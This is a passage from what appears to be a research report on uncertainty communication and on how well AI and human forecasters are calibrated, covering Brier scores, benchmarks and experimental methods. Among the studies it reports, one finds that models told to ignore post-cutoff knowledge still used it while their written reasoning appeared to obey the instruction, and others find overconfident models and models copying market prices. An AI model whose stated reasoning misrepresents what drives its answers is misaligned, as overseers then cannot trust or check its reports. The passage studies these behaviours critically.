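Only the vague sentence lowered trust significantly. Across four experiments, trust in the number fell by 0.15 standard deviations when the uncertainty was given as a range and by 0.55 when it was given in words. In a further test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust. The vague sentence may have lowered trust more partly because it set no limit on the possible error.

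However, readers may notice a range without taking in its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was did not change significantly. An assistant that writes "between 40% and 90%" might therefore sound as sure as one that writes "between 65% and 75%". Widths may be easier to judge for percentages, which run from 0 to 100, than for numbers of unemployed people.

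One objection to communicating strength of evidence at all is that a range or confidence rating gives users something else to misread. Many already misunderstand what a single percentage refers to, and even intelligence analysts and climate scientists confuse their separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

In one experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, however, different aspects of confidence had distinct effects on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced people consistently told these aspects apart when making political forecasts. The labels may therefore cause more confusion than the ideas do. Chatbot users may pay less attention than these participants, so it seems safer to leave out the confidence rating and name what would change the estimate, as ODNI also recommends. For example, a chatbot could say "The ministry's website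 would settle this," which doesn't require a rating scale.

### Three ways to answer about the official

An answer of "about 70%" gives only the probability. The user can't tell whether it comes from ten cases or 1,000, or whether a search could overturn it.

The range in "About 70%, or between 60% and 85% depending on which officials I compare" reflects uncertainty about the turnover rate. A user might expect a search to produce an estimate within that range, but checking the ministry's website would usually move the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

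"**About 70%, because roughly a fifth of such officials leave each year. I have no information about this one from the past 18 months, and the ministry's website would settle it.**" This answer gives the user the grounds for the number and an easy way to replace it with something better. It is also the longest of the three. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, extra text made people more confident, so it may be better for an assistant to say first what information it lacks.

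## Calibration of human forecasters and AI systems

An AI system can explain why it gave an event a 70% chance even if the events it rates at 70% don't happen about 70% of the time. Forecasting tournaments are a good place to check this, because people and AI systems give their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. But tournaments usually rank forecasters by a single accuracy score, and a forecaster can score well while being poorly calibrated.

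### Three parts of a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later ran the rain survey in Eugene, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, of which a share oₖ came true, and ō is the share of all N statements that came true. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

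reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution, a form of discrimination, is high when the groups have very different success rates, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the statements are true.

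Suppose half of the statements in a set are true. A forecaster gives each one a probability of either 90% or 10%, and the side they favour is right 80% of the time. Reliability is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, resolution is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and uncertainty is 0.25.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 80% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
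| Says 80% or 20%, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores much worse than the overconfident one. Correcting the overconfidence would improve that forecaster's score by only 0.01. A calibrated forecaster who said 78% or 22% would also score about 0.17, so two forecasters can get the same score when only one of them is calibrated.

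Suppose an overconfident forecaster's 90% statements are true only 80% of the time, so that they are false 20% of the time rather than 10%. A user who will serve a legal notice only if the chance of having the right name is above 85% would serve it after reading 90%, even though the real chance is below their threshold.

### The human record

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They forecast the same kind of event every day and soon learn whether they were right, so they can notice if their 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Most people get no such feedback on their judgements and tend to be overconfident.

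Groups forecast better than their members because some individual errors cancel out. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers analysed about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Good calibration on average can therefore hide poor calibration on a particular subject.

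AI progress may be one such subject. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a list of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. One miss at 5% could be bad luck, but a series of misses in the same direction is hard to explain by luck.

Superforecasters have the best individual record. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know*, puts their expected calibration error at about 0.03 to 0.05, so their probabilities are typically within a few percentage points of the actual frequencies.

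Short contests provide much less evidence about calibration. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with a betting market on 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, so the company calculated Brier scores for both possible outcomes. If the Democrat won there, the forecasters would score 0.086 and the market 0.101. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The result in one state could therefore move the forecasters' score by 0.022, more than their lead of 0.015 if the Democrat won. Sixteen races are also far too few to show whether either side's 85% forecasts come true 85% of the time.

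### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems answer questions about events that have not happened yet. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these concern one-off events.

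In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance alone would quite often produce a gap like the one observed. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A test with few questions can produce such values even when accuracy really differs.

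The comparison uses a small, old set of human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, counts 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on July 21, 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price.

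After this adjustment, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The two intervals overlap almost entirely. In its own announcement, the institute similarly warned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

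Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the objection is sound, because a comparison with people who forecast once in 2024 can't show how an AI system would do against a team that updates every week.

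The company's other complaint is about systems copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. However, Dominus points out that the superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Copying can therefore explain why a system does well in absolute terms, but not how it would beat the price, and it doesn't obviously favour AI over people.

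The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared in news coverage by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July comparison on November 19. Until new results appear, the claim of parity on this benchmark depends on human forecasts that are more than two years old.

### FutureEval's yearly change

The forecasting site Metaculus has a more recent human baseline. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as automated systems (bots) in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

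Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in spring 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions. It then compared their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast on the 99. Choosing the bots on separate questions avoided selecting ones that had merely been lucky on those 99.

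For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave it 90% and the bots gave it 70%, the bots score about −25. A score of 0 means equal accuracy. The table combines Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the latest figure, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

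| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is clear, since the two intervals are far apart. The further change in summer is much too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The professionals led in every season in the table, but their lead in 2026 was small enough that the bots may be slightly better.

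Individual results favour people a little more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, so part of the bot team's strength came from pooling. But pooling more bots didn't keep helping, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

AI forecasting improved faster than people in the field expected. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought they were close.

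### How calibrated the searching systems are

Neither the ForecastBench ranking nor the FutureEval score separates calibration from resolution. A bot team could match the professionals' score by finding more information, even if its probabilities were less well calibrated, like those of the overconfident forecaster in the worked example.

A search-equipped forecaster built by the investment firm Bridgewater includes a statistical correction for language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%, according to Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. This suggests that systems with search can be miscalibrated. Recalibration of this kind replaces each stated probability with one closer to how often past forecasts at that level came true. For example, it might turn every 60% into 75%.

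If events that a model rates 60% likely happen 75% of the time, the model is underconfident here, and a user who trusts the number will be too cautious. The miscalibration adds 0.15² ≈ 0.02 to the model's Brier score on those forecasts.

Recalibration needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, which a tournament team has and a developer could build. Someone reading a single chatbot reply does not know whether the developer has applied any correction, or in which direction the model tends to err.

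### What one piece of live data is worth

ForecastBench directly tests how much current information helps. The institute runs its baseline models, which don't have the tournament entries' search tools, twice on the same market questions. Only one run's prompt includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due.

Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% earns 50. The last column converts the index back to a Brier score. The benchmark adjusts its scores for difficulty, so they are not directly comparable with Brier scores elsewhere.

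| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
| The same price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 | 0.08 |

Without the price, the models did barely better than someone who answers 50% to every question. Giving them the price cut their error by more than half and improved performance in 29 of 30 runs. They would have done better still by copying the price, so their own reasoning made their forecasts slightly worse.

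A market price is unusually informative because it summarises what many traders have read. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, meaning traders thought those questions were almost settled. The ministry's page would likewise almost settle the question in the official's case.

In an early tournament in 2023, GPT-4 forecast less accurately than a human crowd. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) suggested this was partly because the people could follow the news and the model could not.

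### Confidence without search

Two studies come closest to the case of the assistant without live data, because their models had to answer from training alone. Both used questions from prediction markets, so each question had a precise rule for deciding the outcome.

Nel's December 2025 benchmark, KalshiBench, tested five models on 300 questions from the US exchange Kalshi that were settled after the models' reported cutoffs. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and gave a confidence level. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated, with an explanation of what that means.

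| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Share wrong when confidence was above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five were overconfident, by between 4 and 16 percentage points on average. Their accuracy was also modest, given that a program that always answered "no" would have been right 60% of the time. Statements made with more than 90% confidence (last column) should be wrong less than one time in ten, but they were wrong between about one time in seven and one time in three.

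Nel's headline numbers are much worse than this, but they probably overstate the models' error. The paper reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that four of the five models did worse than someone who always stated the overall rate of "yes" outcomes. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", even if the model had answered "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but put the chance of "yes" below 50% only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answers instead, so a confident, correct "no" was scored as a confident, wrong "yes".

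The table above largely avoids the problem, since it counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, and its published scores look sound. An ordinary user could have the same confusion, because "No (90% confidence)" might mean either that "no" has a 90% chance of being right or that what the user asked about has a 90% chance of being true.

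In *Can LLMs Predict the Future*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) reported a larger test, run in September 2026, that gave four Claude models and two Qwen models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On questions settled after June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who always stated the actual share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows that share in advance, but the small difference shows how little the models could tell about individual questions.

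Li and colleagues split one score, for Claude Opus, into Murphy's three parts. Nel does not, but the published confidence bands for Claude Opus 4.5 are detailed enough to calculate the split.

| Forecasts without search | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Kalshi questions | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Claude Opus, Polymarket questions after June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

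Resolution was the same in both and removed only about a seventh of the uncertainty in the questions, compared with more than a third for the forecaster in the worked example. Perfect calibration would have improved these scores by 0.020 and 0.012. The rest of the error, 0.207 and 0.181, comes from not knowing which events would happen. The estimates in the Kalshi row are rougher because each of its ten bands holds only about 30 forecasts, and chance variation in bands that small tends to inflate both reliability and resolution.

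Most of the difference between the two Brier scores comes from the uncertainty term, which depends on the questions. Nel's comparison of Claude's 0.227 with a typical superforecaster score of 0.15 to 0.20 tells us little because the superforecasters answered different questions, which may have been easier.

An assistant without search could be perfectly calibrated and still be of limited help. Many of its probabilities would have to be close to the base rate, which would not satisfy a user who wanted a clear answer. Training a model to state calibrated probabilities, as Damani and colleagues did, can remove the calibration error but can't give the model information about recent events.

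### What happens at the cutoff

Li and colleagues also compared questions settled before 2025, which the Claude models could have read about, with those settled after June 2025. Opus was less able to tell the cases apart on the later questions, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034, as one would expect if it could no longer recall outcomes. Its calibration improved, however, with reliability moving from 0.023 to 0.012, which means its probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies.

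The researchers meant all the later questions to be new to every Claude model, but they set the dividing date by the model with the earliest training cutoff. They list January 2026 as the cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, so more than 400 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions were settled before its training data ended. This could have helped Sonnet 4.6, but it scored 0.189, about the same as the other models. The Opus models are hardly affected. Tests that use questions about past events can also reveal the answers in other ways.

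Newer versions did not forecast better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and Sonnet 4.6 did not differ reliably from Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since replaced all of these with stronger models, and better reasoning might help a model choose a base rate or notice what a question's wording implies. Still, the result suggests that a newer version number alone is not a reason to trust a forecast made without search.

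After the cutoff, the correlation between the errors of different Claude models also rose, from 0.53 to 0.75. Li and colleagues think the models had converged on the same hedged predictions. A user who asks two versions of Claude about next year's election and gets 65% from both therefore learns little from the second answer.

Scores varied more by subject than by Claude version. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports, which fits the idea that old text is a good guide to things with stable frequencies. But the weather questions may have had more lopsided outcomes, which would lower the uncertainty term in the score. The paper does not report how outcomes were split within each subject, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

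The study treats all questions after the cutoff alike, whether the event came three weeks or a year later. This matters for the official because a turnover estimate should move steadily away from certainty as the information ages, and the results don't show whether models make that adjustment.

### Looking back on one's own answers

People can often tell how well they did on a task, which gives them one advantage over the models that researchers tested. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four language models to answer trivia questions, predict American football games and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Participants estimated their performance before and after each task.

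Both people and models were overconfident before answering the questions. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. In Cash's example of the typical pattern, someone expects to get 18 answers right, gets 15, and then guesses 16. The models did not lower their estimates and, if anything, became more confident.

The most extreme case of poor self-assessment was Gemini on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify about 10 out of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 on average, about as many as people did, so the poor self-assessment was not just because the task was impossible for a language model.

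The team collected the data over two years with successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. Overconfidence persisted across these versions, though all are now old. The study measured overconfidence in the models' estimates of their total scores, which is different from the calibration of single answers. A model could overestimate its total and still give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

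It is less obvious that anyone should adjust their confidence after predicting a football game or an award ceremony, because making a prediction doesn't reveal whether it will come true. Doing a task gives useful feedback only when its difficulty is noticeable. A person who looks at a sketch and recognises nothing learns that the task is hard. Someone asked about an official might likewise notice that they can't recall any recent news about them, and lower their confidence. A model that has just written a fluent sentence about the official may not detect the lack of recent text in the same way.

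Cash suggests asking chatbots how confident they are, because low stated confidence is a good sign that an answer can't be trusted, though high stated confidence doesn't show that it can be. On this evidence, asking "Are you sure?" after the reply is a poor way to find errors, at least with the older models in the study.

### From tournament systems to chat answers

The AI systems that headlines say forecast as well as superforecasters work very differently from a chatbot that gives a percentage in a reply. The winner of the spring FutureEval tournament, according to its developer, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Other entries pool different models. A user who sees such a headline may conclude that the chatbot's percentage is just as good.

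Metaculus's own bots are a closer match to an ordinary assistant with search. Each combines one model with a news summary and a fixed prompt, which contains today's date, the exact conditions for a "yes", and instructions to consider how much time is left and what happens if nothing changes. In spring 2026 none of these bots reached the top ten, for the first time in the series, and only one reached the top twenty. A user's one-line question usually gives the model even less information than these bots receive.

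Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. If so, chatbots may soon forecast as well as tournament systems on questions they research. They would still lag when they answer without searching, because the error then comes mainly from missing information.

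Almost all tournament questions concern public events that will soon have a clear result, so tournaments also provide no evidence about calibration on questions such as a neighbour's salary or a fact settled months ago. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Users ask chatbots for such forecasts all the time, and in November 2026 experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought the best human forecasters did better on them.

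Another difference is who picks the questions. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on a random sample of officials 18 months after its cutoff. It says 72% each time, and 72% are still in office, so its reliability term is zero. But users don't pick officials at random. If most of them ask because of a rumour, perhaps only 46% of the officials they ask about are still in office, the figure from the earlier example about the word "still". The same answers would then give a reliability term of (0.72 − 0.46)² ≈ 0.07, several times larger than the ones measured for Claude. To know how far to trust a chatbot's 72%, one would need a record of the questions people actually ask it and the correct answers.

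## Experimental methods and their weak points

Researchers study how people read probability statements by asking them what a phrase means, what they believe after reading it, and what they would do. Each way of asking can distort the answer.

### What a phrase means

Asking someone for a number is the quickest way to find out what "likely" means to them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested language models this way with two prompts, one that required a single number and one that asked for an explanation. Single numbers are easy to average, but they don't show the range of probabilities that a person would accept for the word.

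A *membership function* keeps that range. The researcher shows a series of probabilities and asks how well each one fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The method relies on the idea that belonging to a category can be a matter of degree. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the linguist George Lakoff applied this idea to hedges in 1973. The table shows two invented readers of "likely".

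| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reader B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both readers would probably answer "70" if asked for one number. But if an assistant whose estimate is 55% said "likely", it would mislead reader A but not reader B.

Rating eleven probabilities for each of ten words takes 110 answers, and people who see the whole scale will think harder about a word than they would in a chat. Averaging people's curves can also produce a curve that matches no one's ratings. For example, the average curve for "possible", the word people disagreed about in Mosteller and Youtz's collection, could have two low peaks.

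Neither instrument shows what people think a percentage refers to, since a person can translate "likely" into 70% and still take that as a share of the vote. Multiple-choice questions can detect this misreading, but guessing inflates the share of correct answers. If a share k of people know the right reading and the rest guess at random among three options, the expected share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/3. If 50% answered correctly, only about 25% would have known the right reading. The options also limit which readings the researcher can find. In the rain study, some readings appeared only when people used their own words.

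Interviews can uncover interpretations that nobody thought to list, but the results depend on who sorts the answers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the first author did the main coding of the eight transcripts and then discussed the categories with the team.

Interviewees' predictions about their own reactions are even weaker evidence. One said a confident error would make them "very mad" and that they "would probably not use AI again". But in the same team's experiment, a high-confidence label only modestly increased the loss of trust after an error.

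### What a reader believes

Researchers usually measure the reader's probability by asking for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI is right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each worked through 30 questions with a scripted AI. After every question, participants learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

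Researchers can't measure discrimination, people's ability to tell a system's correct answers from its incorrect ones, by asking about the system as a whole. They have to ask about each answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

A single estimate also leaves out the strength of the evidence behind it, but Biswas and colleagues had a way to measure this. Before each task, participants gave their current estimate, then said what it would become if the AI's next answer were right (b⁺) and if it were wrong (b⁻). If a belief works like a tally of past cases, the size of the tally is

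1 / (b⁺ − b⁻) − 1

If one new case would move a person from 50% to 55% or 45%, they hold the belief as if it rested on nine earlier cases, whereas a move to 75% or 25% implies only one. The method relies heavily on people's ability to imagine how they would react. Some may answer that a mistake would raise their estimate, and the team set three rules in advance for handling such answers.

The study found that people changed their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule implies. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points of confidence at the end of a task, they started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. People therefore trust an AI more on one kind of question when it has just done well on another, so experimenters need to vary the order of tasks, as this team did. However, the AI's accuracy was fixed at 30% on grammar, 60%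 on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures, so the design can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

### Weight on advice

People may say they trust a system and then ignore it, or follow it without trusting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and argue that trust ratings can't measure this.

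The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. This includes answers people would have given anyway, so 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to answer before and after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people whose first answer was wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right resist incorrect advice.

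Counts of over-reliance suit advice that is simply right or wrong, but they record some good decisions as errors when the advice is a probability. Suppose a user acts on every calibrated 70% statement, when acting makes sense above 50%. About three in ten of the statements will be false, and the experimenter will record those cases as "over-reliance" even though the user made the best available choice each time.

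For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice, as in the city-manager experiment. Of the common measures of reliance, it is the only one that extends to such estimates, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Rearranged, the earlier formula gives

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight |
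|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| 68% | 70% | 75% | 3.5 |
| 68% | 70% | 66% | −1 |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | cannot be computed |

When a person's first estimate is close to the advice, a small movement of the slider can produce an extreme weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that 26% of its weights fell below 0 or above 1. Researchers often change such values to the nearest limit. In that study, doing so produced almost all of the peaks at 0 and 1, which look like people ignoring the advice or adopting it completely.

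A weight above 1 can be sensible. Suppose a user and an assistant both started at 50%, then saw independent pieces of evidence that moved the user to 60% and the assistant to 70%. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or 78%. A user who moves from 60% to 78% has a weight of 1.8. If researchers trim that weight to 1, the user appears to have adopted the assistant's 70%.

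A difference in how much weight people give to advice from an AI and from a person is also hard to interpret, because the adviser's label can suggest how good the advice is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

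The choice of task also affects the results. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people changed their answers more often after advice from an AI on questions about art, cities and census data, but more often after advice from a human on questions about sarcasm. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people gave advice from an algorithm about 0.11 more weight than advice from a crowd, with a larger gap on harder problems. An experiment with a single task could therefore find that people favour AI advice or that they favour human advice.

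### Bets and checks

A paid bet gives people a reason to report what they believe. The experimenter might pay £1 minus the squared error of the stated probability, in pounds. As with the Brier reward for models, an honest report earns the most on average, but not by much. Someone who believes 70% and reports 80% earns, on average, one penny less (0.1² × £1) than if they had reported 70%.

Another method is to offer people a choice between a bet that pays £1 if the official is still in office and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning £1. The experimenter varies the ticket's chance and takes the value at which a person switches as their probability. This requires many choices, and a dislike of unknown odds can make the figure too low.

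Money also gives people a reason to cheat. Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3 for performance, not for accurate beliefs. They excluded 35 of 293 submissions because participants broke the rules, for example by trying to access the stored solutions.

Self-reports and logs can disagree about how often people check an answer. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no uncertainty display reported using an internet search on about half of the questions, while the logs recorded one on 34%. Some participants may have exaggerated, and others may have searched in another browser tab, which a log of the study's own search panel would not record.

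The panel also sat beside the answer, which the team suspects encouraged checking. The choice of participants presumably encouraged it too, since all had a university degree and the team dropped 83 of its 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. Ordinary users may well check less than either measure suggests.

### Differences from real use

Participants in the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues had nothing at stake, which may have made the measured effect too small. But they had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, which could have made the effect too large, because a hurried user might overlook the small label. They also could not ask the chatbot a follow-up question.

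Some participants could also have answered the question without the AI's help. One version asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, which takes only school physics to work out. The low-confidence wording for this question included the warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world", which is strange enough to affect ratings for reasons unrelated to confidence.

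The team attached high and low labels to right and wrong answers alike. This separates the effect of the label from the effect of the answer, but it also makes the label useless for judging whether an answer is right, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. They could not discover this from one example, so the small effect in the experiment is that of a label with no track record. People who saw twenty answers and learned which were right would have good reason to stop reading such labels, and to rely more on labels that matched the answers.

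Simulated AI systems have a similar drawback. Raees and Papangelis found that 7 of their 22 experiments simulated the AI, and that most studied one-off interactions. A script lets the experimenter set accuracy at exactly 60%, as Biswas and colleagues did. But they placed the errors at random within each task, whereas a real assistant without search will make mistakes mainly about facts that change, a pattern users can learn to notice.

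### Small effects and large samples

Effects of wording on belief are often small, and small effects need many participants. The *standardised difference* d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. To detect it at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, each group needs about

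n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| Standardised difference | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.30 | 174 |
| 0.15 | 697 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 |

The high and low labels in the screenshot experiment differed by about 0.16, so a study of that effect needs roughly 600 to 700 people per group.

Villavicencio and colleagues planned for a larger effect and had 48 people per group. Each person gave eight answers, which provide less information than one answer from each of eight people would. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, as the team assumed, each group provides about as much information as 160 independent answers, enough to detect a difference of 0.31.

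If the true difference were 0.15, the study would not detect it nearly three times in four. Any significant result in the right direction would have to be at least 0.22, which would exaggerate the effect. The study's null result is therefore weak evidence that a single percentage has no effect on agreement with the AI.

Testing whether an effect depends on another factor takes even more people. To learn whether disclosing old information matters more for an AI than for a person, for example, a researcher has to compare two differences. Detecting a gap of 0.15 between them takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups.

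### Testing forecasters on the past

Some comparisons between AI and human forecasters use questions whose outcomes are already known. This saves months of waiting, but information about the outcome can reach the model, a problem researchers call *leakage*.

Some test questions reveal their own answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the hypothetical example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster tested in 2025 who knows the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had settled early in this way. Questions written from news reports after the event can also reveal the answer. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened.

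Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 settled questions, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. In one case, an article from 2016 had a sidebar reporting a missile launch in December 2023.

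The team then took 93 questions with a page that revealed the answer and had a language model forecast them. Its Brier score was 0.11 with the pages that leaked most and 0.24 with clean ones. Leakage would inflate accuracy less on average across all questions, because the team chose these for their leaks. But the model did no better with clean pages than with no pages, so some of search's apparent benefit in past tests may come from leakage.

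*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four safeguards against leaks of the outcome: a date filter, a language model that screens the search results, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that publish the outcome. Even with these safeguards, the way today's search engine ranks old pages reflects what later became important.

Researchers can turn search off and use only questions settled after the model's training cutoff, but reported cutoffs are approximate. As a buffer, Li and colleagues left all questions settled in the first half of 2025 out of their Polymarket test.

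An easier method is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. On questions whose outcomes the models had probably met in training, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between their scores and those on questions that were new to them. The instruction changes what a model writes but not the weights that encode the outcome. The written reasoning kept to the date limit in about 98% of cases, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

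The new questions might have been harder, so the team checked this with questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 on them. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, did worse, at 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so leakage explains the difference better than difficulty or skill.

Questions about future events avoid these problems because their outcomes can't leak before they exist. These questions take months to settle, and a model can still copy a market price, but they remain the soundest test of forecasting. For facts like the official's position, the nearest equivalent is to ask about a change that happened after the model's release, with search turned off.

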